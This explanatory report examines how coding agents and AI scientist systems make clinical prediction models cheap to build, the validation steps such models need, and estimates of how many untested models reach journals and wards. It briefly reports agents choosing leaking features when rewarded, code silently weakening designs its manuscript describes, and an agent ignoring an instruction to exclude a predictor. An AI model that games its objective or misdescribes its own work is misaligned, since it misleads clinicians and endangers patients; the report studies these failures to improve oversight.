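# Cheap medical AI development: how unvalidated clinical models spread, and the checks that would stop them

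## The argument about cost, and the terms it needs

A clinical model is any AI model meant to inform patient care. Some read medical images. Others, called clinical prediction models, are formulas or programs that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. Building a clinical model used to take a clinician who knew the problem, engineers who could write the code, and months of work from both. Coding agents have changed the engineering part. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and revises its work with little human help. Some research groups have combined agents into AI scientist systems, which carry a study from the research idea through the experiments to a finished manuscript.

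*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for medicine. It argues that the system could widen participation in medical AI and spread useful solutions faster by reducing the time and expertise needed to turn an idea into a polished paper. Among its limitations, the paper concedes that every experiment used a predefined dataset, with too little testing on other kinds of data. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that run long computational experiments, makes a similar promise in its impact statement but warns that people may over-trust the resulting models if validation is weak.

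A good score on a ready-made dataset comes early in the long process of developing a medical AI model, and most of the terms in this subject refer to later steps.

### From idea to patient

Sepsis makes a good running example. It is a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year. Antibiotics and fluids work better when given early, so hospitals want a warning. Many American hospitals get theirs from the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems builds into its electronic health records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient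 every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

The full process for developing such a model is to define its purpose, collect data, train it, validate it internally and then externally, run an impact study, complete a legal review, publish, put the model into use and monitor it. Real projects often do these steps out of order. For example, by August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were running version 2 of its sepsis prediction model. The first multicentre test by outsiders, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), came out the following February.

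Intended use, meaning a model's stated purpose, patients, users and setting, comes first because everything later depends on it. "Predicts sepsis" is too vague to count as an intended use. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), a transcript of the US regulator's file on one product, describes software that monitors every adult from arrival in the emergency department, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The older product in the same file, Sepsis ImmunoScore, gives a single score, and only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Good results at sorting suspected cases are therefore weak evidence that a model can find unsuspected ones.

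The developer then needs data and a record of where it came from. Data provenance is the documentation of who collected a dataset, when, where, how and from whom. For sepsis, it should also cover who decided which patients had the condition, because researchers have to work that out from the records afterwards. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic when a culture and a course of antibiotics coincided with a rise of at least two points on a standard organ-failure score. Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter version of that score. Changing the rule changes which patients the model is trained on as examples of sepsis.

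In training, software adjusts the model until its scores fit the past cases. Two faults at this stage can make a bad model look excellent. One is data leakage, where the model is developed with information it would not have in real use, such as a laboratory result from six hours after the moment of prediction. Agents are prone to this; in the *LeakBench* (2026) experiments, they picked leaking features when the objective rewarded doing so. The other is shortcut learning, where the model relies on a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in the data but is not a sign of the disease. The standard example is the chest drain in X-rays. Doctors often insert one after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a model can score well by spotting the drain.

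The first version of the Epic model had a related problem because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Wong and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the model's poor performance elsewhere. An antibiotic order may well be in the record when the model makes its prediction, so this is not necessarily leakage. But a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, and learns nothing new from an alert that relies on the order.

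Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the same source as its training data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show why testing on the training patients is unreliable. They repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, fitted a model of the risk of death to each sample, and scored each model on the same sample. With small samples, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the whole trial.

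That score was the AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to develop sepsis. Halving all of that model's predictions would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a patient whose real risk is 20% would appear to be at 10%, and a developer who checks only the AUROC would miss the error. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), the strongest coding agents built models with competitive main scores, but their risk estimates were worse calibrated than those of simple baseline models.

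External validation tests the finished model on patients from another hospital, population or period. For the first Epic model, the company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from outside studies. Performance does not always fall. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. However, the meaning of a given score varied between health systems. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A shared threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% in Atlanta.

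Measured accuracy also depends on how predictions are counted. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 at the Tufts hospitals near Boston when they used the highest score from each hospital stay, and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. Even when counted per stay, most alerts were false. Out of 1,000 stays, about 33 involved sepsis. Alerting at a score of 25 caught roughly 20 of them and also flagged about 120 patients who never developed it. These results support the view of Collins and colleagues that the label "validated" is unhelpful and arguably misleading, because it shows only that someone ran a test, not where, on whom or with what result.

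All of this can happen on stored records. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but the staff treating them see none of its output. The Tufts hospitals were running the Epic model this way when Tuttle's team collected their data. Performance can fall sharply at this stage. *The silent trial* reports that a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had an AUROC of 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in its silent trial. Its developers traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

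A model can predict accurately and still fail to help patients, because staff ignore its alerts or would have acted anyway. An impact study measures whether using the model changes decisions or patient outcomes. Boussina and colleagues ran one at two emergency departments in San Diego, where a sepsis model called COMPOSER sent alerts to nurses. In the five months after launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the researchers projected from the earlier trend. The result is encouraging, but the researchers did not randomise patients, only one of the two departments had a significant drop in deaths, and the study did not cover patients without sepsis who may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

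Legal review determines whether the developer may sell the model for its intended use. In the United States this usually requires clearance, which is permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a device, most often because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) record for the Bayesian Health product lists an application in March 2025, a decision in April 2026, and Sepsis ImmunoScore as the comparison device. Some software never enters this process because US law excludes certain decision-support functions from the definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

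Researchers can publish a paper, the code or the trained model at almost any point, even the day the training run ends. To use a model, a hospital must also choose the alert threshold, who receives the alert and how long to mute repeats. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, better-timed ones. Someone must then keep monitoring the model, since patients and record systems change. According to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, studies repeatedly call for named owners, feedback channels and a way to retire failing models, but there is little direct evidence of how hospitals do any of this.

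### The worry and the hope

Pujol, Oettl and colleagues (2026) warn in *From code to care in hours* that it is now as easy to build a sepsis predictor as a meeting scheduler. A faulty predictor can do far more harm than a faulty scheduler. Their argument has four steps, ending with the conclusion.

1. Building a clinical model gets cheaper.
2. Patients, access to data and reviewers limit how fast anyone can check one.
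3. Some routes to publication and use do not require the checks.
4. So more untested models will circulate.

The step about building covers only the early part of the route, from a dataset to a trained model and a written paper. In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) already expected better algorithms to lead to "industrial-level production" of prediction models.

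The step about checking applies to only part of that work. A good deal of checking is computation, which agents also make cheaper; an agent can draw a calibration plot in seconds. But agents cannot shorten the wait for enough patients to fall ill. In the study by Wong and colleagues, Oregon Health & Science University needed more than 17 months to accumulate 2,326 sepsis cases. An outside hospital also has to agree to share its records, and a qualified person has to read the result.

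The step about routes explains how untested models get out. Suppose, for illustration, that a region builds ten models a year and can properly test ten, and then coding agents raise the number built to a hundred. If every journal, model repository and hospital requires the tests, ninety models wait in a queue and none of them are used on patients. If some don't require the tests, part of the ninety gets through.

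An untested model can "circulate" in journals or in hospitals, and the dangers are very different. In a journal, it wastes readers' time and may mislead the next researcher, while on a ward it can delay treatment. So far, far more models have been published than used. Collins and colleagues cite a count of more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone, and say that very few prediction models reach routine practice.

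The hopeful argument also starts from the falling cost of building models. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* that clinicians hold the data and often know exactly which model would help, but cannot build it. Companies have little reason to build a model for one clinic or one awkward step in a workflow. If an agent can do the engineering, these problems become worth solving. One clinician in the study asked for a second reader that would flag only small collapses at the top of the lung. The agent built one with a cautious default threshold, and on X-rays from two outside hospitals it raised false alerts on fewer than 1% of normal lung tops. But three of the six clinicians who tried the system said that its models need extensive external testing before clinical use.

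Both conclusions can be true. Cheaper development can give a children's ward a tool that nobody would have sold it, and can also put an untested sepsis predictor into the hospital next door. A shortage of checking hurts both sides of the argument, because good tools wait in the same queue as bad ones. Pujol and colleagues argue that making patients wait for perfect tools could itself be unethical.

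So the disagreement is about the routes by which models reach patients. If every model must first be tested on new patients, cheap development mainly gives the testers more candidates to choose from, and the drawback is delay. If developers can bypass that test, useful and useless models will both reach patients, and doctors will struggle to tell them apart because each comes with a tidy paper and a high AUROC.

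## How a coding agent builds a clinical model, and what that saves

Software that builds prediction models for clinicians who cannot program existed before coding agents. AutoPrognosis 2.0, an open-source package from 2023, searched combinations of standard methods for the one that best fitted a table of patient data. In *Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies*, Tayebi Arasteh, Han and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the data from four published studies with no advice on method. Its models were about as accurate as the ones a data scientist built by hand.

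In both cases the data was a table with one row per patient. Building a model from medical images takes much more engineering. Someone has to choose a neural network, prepare the images, write a training program and run it for hours on graphics processors (GPUs), usually many times. Coding agents can now do most of this.

### From a sentence to a trained model

The clearest worked example comes from University Hospital Aachen, where Zhao and colleagues built the prototype behind the second reader for small lung collapses. Their April 2026 tests covered five tasks, each starting with a plain-language request like one a clinician might make. One request was for a model to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles, and it included the instruction "Please try your best to not miss a single case."

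The system handles a request in three stages. One language model, Claude Opus 4.6, does all of them under different instructions.

1. The semantic parser turns the request into a structured description of the task, including what to predict and which measure of success comes first.
2. The task initializer writes a first version of the code that runs, with a network, a training recipe and a scoring program.
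3. The autonomous developer improves that code. It proposes a change, runs the changed program for 40 minutes on two GPUs, and compares the score with the best so far. If the score is better, the change stays. If not, the agent goes back to the earlier code. It can do this for up to 30 rounds.

The agent compares versions of the model by their scores on images kept out of training. After 30 comparisons, the winner's score is a little too high, because some versions score well by luck. The researchers therefore kept a separate test set hidden from the agent and used it once per task, after the loop had finished, as in *Auto-MD-bench*.

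| Task | Measure on the test set | Comparison model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort skin lesions into eight types | AUROC | 0.879 | 0.915 |
| Tell melanoma from moles | AUROC | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Find wrist fractures in children's X-rays | F1 | 0.844 | 0.870 |
| The same, with fractures marked on only 5% of training images | F1 | 0.664 | 0.813 |
| Detect a collapsed lung without relying on chest drains | Share of false positives in patients with drains (lower is better) | 60% | 31% |

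F1 combines the share of real fractures the model finds with the share of its alerts that are right, and a perfect score is 1. In the first four rows, the comparison model is the agent's own first version, so the jump from 0.775 to 0.942 shows tuning helped a lot, but not whether a good engineer would have done better.

Some studies directly compare AI-generated models with human-built ones on tables of patient data. In *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to predict death within a year of a hip fracture, using records of 2,604 patients at one Israeli hospital. They ran the code unchanged and got an AUROC of 0.844, against 0.846 for their preferred hand-tuned model. But they had written the prompt to reproduce their own method, so it already contained some of their expertise.

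A high AUROC does not mean that the model does what the clinician asked. At a threshold that clears 80 of every 100 harmless moles, the Aachen melanoma model caught 91 of every 100 melanomas, up from 60 for the first version, but the request was to miss none. Hardly any model can do that without flagging nearly every mole, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra melanoma caught, and the request didn't specify this. In the eight-type task, the request prioritised melanoma and the agent adjusted the training to emphasise it, but the final model still missed about a quarter of melanomas.

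The ChatGPT study from 2024 has a starker case, in a dataset from screening for cancer of the lower oesophagus in China. ChatGPT's model had a higher AUROC than the published one (0.979 against 0.960), but at its chosen threshold it caught only 45.7% of cases, compared with 94.5% for the published model. The data scientist's rebuilt model caught 49.7%, so the problem was not peculiar to ChatGPT. The likely cause is a default threshold. Only about 2% of the people tested had the disease, so overall accuracy is the wrong goal for this screening test, because a model can maximise it by classifying nearly everyone as healthy.

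The wrist task with few marked images gives a better idea of the engineering involved. Only 425 training images had boxes drawn around the fractures. Another 7,637 had just a label, fracture or no fracture. The agent wasn't told this and worked it out by inspecting the data. Its first gain came from using larger batches of images, which fitted more training into the 40 minutes. After seeing many false alarms, it changed the mix to two fracture-free images for each one with a fracture. The biggest gain came next, when the agent trained a model on the marked images, used it to draw boxes on 6,192 others, and trained a second model on the whole collection. The final model found 72% of fractures, up from 51%, while the share of its alerts that were right fell from 96% to 94%.

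These are all established techniques. Zhao and colleagues compare the agent to a mid-level engineer who searches among known methods, and they expect it to do worse where the solution depends on specialist knowledge or a hospital's undocumented habits. Thirteen of the 30 rounds in the wrist task produced no improvement.

### The chest-drain experiment

The collapsed-lung task tested whether the agent could avoid a shortcut, detecting the chest drain instead of the collapse. The Aachen team used a public set of chest X-rays in which a drain was visible in 59.9% of the training images with a collapsed lung, but in only 10.2% of the others. Predicting a collapse from the drain alone gives an AUROC of 0.746. A model that relies on the drain would keep reporting a collapse in patients whose lung has recovered but who still have the drain in, and these patients have frequent follow-up X-rays.

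The dataset has no labels for drains, so the researchers used their system to build a drain detector from other X-rays on which people had marked the drains, then ran it on every image in the dataset. The clinician then told the system that the clinical model relied on drains and asked it to reduce that reliance.

The agent cross-tabulated drains against diagnoses and confirmed the pattern. It then developed a remedy over 30 runs. It balanced each training batch across the four combinations of collapse and drain, so that a drain was less predictive of collapse within a batch. It also added a side branch to the network to predict from its internal features whether a drain was present, and trained the main network to make that prediction fail. The strength of this second measure needed tuning, because a weak setting did little and a strong one made training unstable. The agent also used two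 standard methods for curbing overconfident predictions.

Patients with drains accounted for 60% of false positives in the comparison model, which was trained with no instruction about drains, and 31% in the final model. Because they made up about 10% of patients without a collapse, 31% was still roughly three times their share. For patients who had a drain and no collapse, the median predicted probability of a collapse fell from 0.55 to 0.38.

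The headline figure is a share, so it could have fallen because other false alarms went up, although the drop in predicted probabilities makes that less likely. The same drain detector also supplied the labels for both training and evaluation, so any error it makes affects both.

The experiment doesn't show that the agent finds shortcuts nobody has named. The clinician had identified the drain as the problem, and the researchers had supplied a drain label for every image. An unsuspected shortcut would have no such warning or labels. The loop doesn't help either, because it keeps whatever raises the score on images from the same source, and relying on drains raises that score. The comparison model, the closest case in the experiment to one without a warning, relied heavily on drains.

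Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that real shortcuts often come from differences between hospitals, how machines take the images, labelling habits or the mix of patients, and may not show up in public datasets. To test whether an agent can find one, an experiment would need a known shortcut that is neither mentioned in the request nor labelled in the data. Until agents pass such tests, the system needs a clinician who knows what could go wrong.

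### From a research idea to a manuscript

The Aachen system produces a trained model for a question the clinician chooses. Medical AI Scientist, which Wu and colleagues built, also writes the paper and can choose the research idea. It has three parts.

The Idea Proposer searches the medical and technical literature, looks for a recent technique that suits the task, and writes a research plan with references for each design choice. Its designers describe this as joint reasoning between a clinician and an engineer, but language-model agents play both roles. Another agent sends weak plans back and rejects those that break ethical rules. The Experimental Executor then gathers code, splits the plan into steps, runs them in an isolated software environment and compares the results with the plan. The Manuscript Composer drafts the paper from the logs, draws the figures, reports the origin, licence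 and ethical approval of each dataset, and corrects formatting errors until the document compiles.

Wu and colleagues measured how often experiments ran successfully on 57 research problems. The rate was 0.91 when the system reproduced a published method, 0.93 when it developed a new idea from papers it had been given, and 0.86 when it had only a task and a dataset. GPT-5 without the system achieved between 0.60 and 0.75. These are good engineering results, but to count as successful, a program only had to run to the end, reduce its error on the training data, and save a usable model, so a lung model that had learned to spot drains would qualify.

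An earlier system, *M3Builder* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), had a somewhat stricter test. It counted a run as successful only if the trained model's performance on test data was within an acceptable range, and 66 of 70 runs passed with the best language model tried. In a smaller comparison, switching off the automatic repair of errors cut the success rate from 82% to 21%. Much of the progress therefore comes from agents that read an error message, fix the code and try again.

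Wu and colleagues recruited ten researchers with more than five years of experience publishing on AI in healthcare to rate papers without knowing who or what had written them. There were 20 papers, all about grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The system wrote five, and the other fifteen were well-cited human papers from three conferences. The scores were close on novelty, coherence, clarity and reproducibility, but the system's papers scored somewhat lower on the breadth of their experiments, with 3.44 out of 5 against 3.68. An automated reviewer, not the experts, gave a separate overall score of 4.60 out of 10 to the system's papers and 4.86 to papers from the leading conference of the three.

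Five papers on one much-studied task is a small sample. The experts also judged only the text, rating "reproducibility" by whether the paper described its method in enough detail, without rerunning the code. Wu and colleagues admit that the system's designs can become too intricate, and that the code may then silently simplify or weaken parts of them. A reader of the manuscript might not notice that the model differs from its description.

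One of the system's manuscripts also passed peer review at ICAIS 2025, a conference about AI scientist systems that accepted 36.8% of its 114 submissions. This is evidence that the system can write an acceptable paper, but it is weaker evidence about medicine because ICAIS is not a medical conference. Wu and colleagues also say the system's methods do not yet match the best existing ones.

### Which stages agents do worst

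Agents are better at planning a study and getting the software to run than at checking whether the result is right. In *AutoMedBench*, Liu, Song and colleagues scored thousands of agent runs on medical imaging tasks in five stages: plan, setup, validate, inference (running the model on the images) and submit. Setup was the strongest stage on average and validate the weakest. "Validate" here means the agent checks its own pipeline before relying on it, a much weaker check than validation on patients. Of the errors the researchers tagged, 37.7% were verification failures, 38.1% were submission failures and 0.9% came from misunderstanding the task.

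The benchmark does not, however, test training, the stage where data leakage and shortcut learning mostly get in. Under the rules on the project's website, UC Santa Cruz and NVIDIA's *Towards Medical AutoResearch*, agents only run existing models and may not train or adjust them. A language model also grades the planning, setup and validation stages, so the exact scores are less certain than the overall pattern.

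The pattern is similar in research outside medicine. The nine systems in *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) averaged 60.9 points for designing and planning a study, 42.2 for carrying out the experiments and 45.7 for analysis and writing. Some of the weakness comes from mistakes made in earlier stages. When the evaluators tested three of the systems one stage at a time, so that errors could not carry over, overall scores rose by 12 to 21 points.

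Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital looked at the errors themselves in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026). They chose a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, because its data and analysis code were public and they could check every answer. They gave the data to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 27 independent runs. The agent only proposed research questions in nine runs, wrote and carried out its own analysis plan in another nine, and followed a plan the researchers had written in the last nine.

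The agent chose the right statistical methods in all nine of its own plans, but it made mistakes in the code. In seven of those nine runs, it left 184 eyes out of the analysis of the first outcome. The researchers traced the error to a strict inequality, which meant "more than" where the study had "at least". When the researchers supplied the plan, the agent nearly always selected the right eyes, but it often included the number of injections in the statistical model, although they had told it not to and explained why. One of the main estimates should have been 1.43, meaning that patients who started with slightly better sight reached good vision at 1.43 times the rate of the others. In four of the eight completed runs, it was between 1.22 and 1.26.

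Such errors produced no warning. In one run the agent divided the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, which raised the model's score for ranking patients from 0.749 to 0.867, so the error looked like an improvement. In the same run, the agent reversed the direction of another effect and wrote that better sight at the start was "paradoxically" linked to losing good vision sooner. Of 17 written summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two had errors that could matter clinically.

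Repeating the analysis would not have caught the missing eyes, because independent runs made the same mistake. A good plan did not guarantee good code either. The two best plans led to some of the worst results, and the vaguest led to one of the most accurate selections of patients. None of the original runs checked the statistical assumptions behind the model, but the agent did so in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers later asked. A careful user who knows what to ask for can therefore get much better work from the same agent.

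The test covered one model on one dataset that people had already cleaned, and the task was a statistical analysis rather than a prediction model. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. The human analysis also had a flaw, which the agent copied. It did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient.

One response to weak checking is to have a different agent do the checking. *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes AMID, a system in which several worker agents try different methods in parallel and none can approve its own results. A reviewer agent checks that each attempt used the right data split, calculated the measure correctly and produced complete output. A score counts only if the attempt passes.

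On 20 medical imaging challenges, with 24 hours and one GPU for each, AMID beat three earlier agent systems on 19 and tied on one. It also matched or beat the reference scores from the original human competitions on four, including the detection of abnormal teeth in dental X-rays (0.49 against 0.40). It was far behind on others, scoring 0.19 against 0.91 at improving ultrasound images and 0.33 against 0.73 at classifying the layout of brain arteries on CT scans. The comparison with human teams is only rough, because the competitions used different test images and gave their teams more training data.

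It is not clear how much of AMID's advantage comes from the reviewer, since the team has yet to run the system without it. The ultrasound failure also points to a weakness that a reviewer cannot fix. A stronger kind of model was slow and unstable early in training, so AMID dropped it for one that looked better within the time limit. Any loop that compares methods on short runs, including the Aachen loop with its 40-minute rounds, is biased toward methods that do well early.

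### What it costs, and what stays expensive

The computing is cheap. Thirty rounds of 40 minutes take 20 hours, so an Aachen model needs at most about 40 GPU-hours, and an AMID model needs 24. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the Aachen model would cost at most about $80 and the AMID model $48.

The language model costs extra, because providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The token counts Feng and colleagues report add up to roughly 225,000 to 400,000 per model, depending on the type of task. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, that is between $1 and $2. Larger teams of agents that work for a full day use far more tokens. Liu, Jiang and colleagues call cost the main limitation of AMID, and it kept them from testing every challenge with more than one language model.

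The saving in human work is harder to measure, because the comparisons above cover only accuracy and not how long a human team would take on the same task. Still, an agent that trains an image model within a day from a one-paragraph prompt does work that used to take an engineer weeks.

Collecting and preparing data still takes a lot of work. The hip-fracture study used nearly seven years of records from a hospital whose database was already well organized. The researchers took deaths from a government registry and checked them by hand against the medical records, and they describe expert knowledge as essential for preparing the data. The eye study used data from 118,255 clinic visits. Agents can reduce some of this work. The wrist-fracture model, for example, learned from 425 marked images, but measuring its accuracy still required test images on which radiologists had drawn the fractures.

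Someone also has to audit the agent's program line by line, which the Moorfields researchers call a "verification time-tax". They had a correct answer to compare it with, but a hospital building a new model has none. A person who can do this audit could probably have written much of the code, so a careful team saves less than the computing bill suggests. Only a careless team that skips the audit gets the full saving.

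How much time an agent saves therefore depends on where the data comes from. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to collect and label its data and three months to build the model. An agent that does all the building in a day shortens the project by about a quarter. If the data is a free download, the project shrinks from three months to a day. Nearly all the image models described here were built from public datasets, and coding agents will add the most new models where such data exists, whether or not any clinic needs them.

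## Estimating how many weak models would get through

Researchers were publishing large numbers of untested clinical models long before coding agents existed. For decades, ordinary statistics software has been able to fit a prediction model to a table of patient records in seconds, so building the model was already the easy part of the job. The record from those years is the closest thing to a test of the argument that making models easier to build puts more untested ones into circulation.

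### A quarter of a million articles

Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated how many articles had ever developed a clinical prediction model. Their search of PubMed and Embase, two large indexes of medical papers, returned 5.7 million records for 1995 to 2020. That was too many to read, so they screened a random sample of 410 records from each year by hand, 10,660 in total, and found 222 that developed a model. For each year, they multiplied the share of sampled records that developed a model by the total number of records, and they corrected for the few relevant papers such a search misses. They estimated 147,714 articles, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 125,000 to 170,000.

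Their estimate of about 248,000 articles covers 1950 to 2024. Of these, 100,000 come from a regression that extends the trend beyond the sampled years, so two-fifths of the total is extrapolated. Arshi and colleagues regard the estimate as a lower bound because they counted only articles in English and used search terms that predate the popularity of machine learning. The estimate counts articles, some of which update an old model instead of introducing a new one. No sampled article is later than 2020, so the figure doesn't reflect any effect of coding agents.

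The growth fits the idea that cheaper development leads to more models. It sped up from 2010, and the researchers note that others have proposed easier access to data and analysis tools as a cause. *Changes in prediction modelling in biomedicine* (Lusa, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that by 2023, about one in 25 papers in PubMed matched a search for "prediction model" or "predictive model", more than double the share twenty years earlier. That is a loose measure, since a paper can mention a model without building one.

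The same sampling method gives an estimate of about 36,000 articles between 1995 and 2020 that tested an existing model on other patients, only one for every four that developed a model.

### What happened to 109 of the models

Even that ratio overstates how widely models are tested, because the tests cluster on a few of them. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) followed up the 109 articles in the sample that had used regression, the older family of statistical methods. They screened 5,821 publications that had cited these articles by February 2022, looking for external validations and impact studies.

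Eighteen of the 109 articles described a model that was later externally validated. Adjusted for recent models having had less time, the estimated chance of validation was 13% within five years and 16% within ten. It was about the same for models published before and after 2010. One model had 25 validation articles. Only one of the 109 articles had a model with an impact study, so the estimated chance of an impact study within ten years was about 1%.

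Some models went untested because outsiders had no way to test them, not only because testers were scarce. Just 37 of the 109 articles printed the complete formula, and outsiders cannot test a model they don't have. Models presented in a usable form, such as a formula, a chart or a points score, were later validated at about four times the rate of the others, although with so few validations the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 11. The size of the original study made no visible difference to the validation rate.

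### The covid-19 wave

In 2020 demand for models jumped, hospitals collected large amounts of data on covid-19, and research teams rushed to use it. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a running review of the resulting models, last updated in 2022. The count of more than 600 prognostic models comes from that update. The exact figure is 606, made up of 225 tests of existing models and 381 new models, all from roughly the first year of the pandemic.

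The reviewers rated each study with PROBAST, a standard tool that covers the choice of patients, the predictors, the outcome and the statistical analysis. A rating of "high risk of bias" means the reported accuracy is probably too high, but it does not prove that the model fails.

| Rating | Share of the 606 models and validations |
|---|---|
| High risk of bias | 545 (90%) |
| Unclear | 32 (5%) |
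| Low risk of bias | 29 (5%) |

Only seven of the 381 new models had a low risk of bias. The most common fault was too little data. Half of the models were built on data from 414 patients or fewer, and typically only about 74 patients had the outcome the model was meant to predict. The next most common fault was incomplete testing, often because the researchers never checked calibration.

Wynants and colleagues found eight models that combined adequate performance with a low risk of bias, and they wanted further validation even for those. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies of models that read chest X-rays or CT scans for covid-19 and found that none of the models had potential clinical use.

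Haste explains only part of this. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, used the same tool to assess 152 models for cancer patients and people at risk of cancer, all published in 2019, before the pandemic. They rated 84% at high risk of bias and 5% at low risk.

The covid-19 models were hard to test afterwards. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* notes that every model for predicting deaths that the reviewers had listed by July 2020 had a high risk of bias on at least one count, so its validation had to use flawed models. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* started with 144 models to test on patients in low- and middle-income countries. It dropped 35 for serious bias, 94 because the hospitals had not recorded the necessary predictors, and 11 because it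 could not obtain the full model, which left four.

### A worked example

These reviews suggest rough values for a simple calculation, but the numbers are illustrative. Suppose developers build 1,000 models and 10% are sound, meaning they would work on their intended patients. A check, such as a journal's review or a hospital committee, passes 90% of the sound models and 20% of the unsound ones. Then 90 sound models and 180 unsound ones get through, so only a third of the models that pass are sound.

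Now suppose that agents raise the number of models to 10,000, and that the sound share falls to 5% because more people build models without knowing what can go wrong. The table shows how the same check and a much stricter one would perform.

| Models built | Sound share before the check | Unsound models the check passes | Sound models passed | Unsound models passed | Sound share after the check |
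|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 2% | 450 | 190 | 70% |

The calculation is the same as for a diagnostic test and is simplest in odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a model is sound by the ratio of the pass rate for sound models to the pass rate for unsound ones. For the weaker check the ratio is 90 to 20, or 4.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4.5 to 9, which is a one in three chance that the model is sound. For the stricter check the ratio is 45.

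The number of models does not appear in that formula. If developers built ten times as many and 10% were still sound, a third of those that passed would still be sound, but 1,800 unsound models would get through instead of 180. The share of passed models that are sound falls when a smaller proportion of the models built are sound.

Nobody has measured whether agents make the mix of sound and weak models worse, and they could improve it. In the covid-19 review, 151 of the 606 ratings were low-risk on everything except the analysis. If agents had done all of those analyses properly, the low-risk share would have risen from 5% to 30%. With 30% in the example, 66% of the models that passed the weaker check would be sound. But this is a best case, because some analyses were faulty for having too few patients, which better code cannot fix.

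Adding a second check helps only if it catches weak models that the first one misses. If the batch of 10,000 went through two independent checks of the weaker kind, just over half of the models that passed both would be sound. Two checks that rely on the developer's own test images would do little better than one, since an X-ray model that has learned to spot chest drains would pass both.

### Waste or harm

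Journals describe far more models than hospitals use, so even if many more are developed, most might never be used. The pandemic offers some support for this objection. In *Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19*, Mann, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) searched news reports, company pages and government documents as well as journals for AI tools that hospitals, clinics or the public had used. They found 66, of which 34 were existing products that developers had either left unchanged or adapted, and they saw no sign of a major surge in adoption. Most of the hundreds of new models in the journals seem never to have been used in practice.

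However, the tools that did reach patients had undergone little testing. Mann and colleagues found no public evidence for 24 of the 66. Developers were involved in 60 of the studies on the others, and 59 of those 60 favoured using the tool, compared with 14 of the 30 independent studies. Only one study measured a tool's effect on patients' health, and it was not a randomised trial, even though 16 of the tools had clearance or another form of authorisation from the FDA. Three of the 12 tools used in China had each handled more than 100,000 cases.

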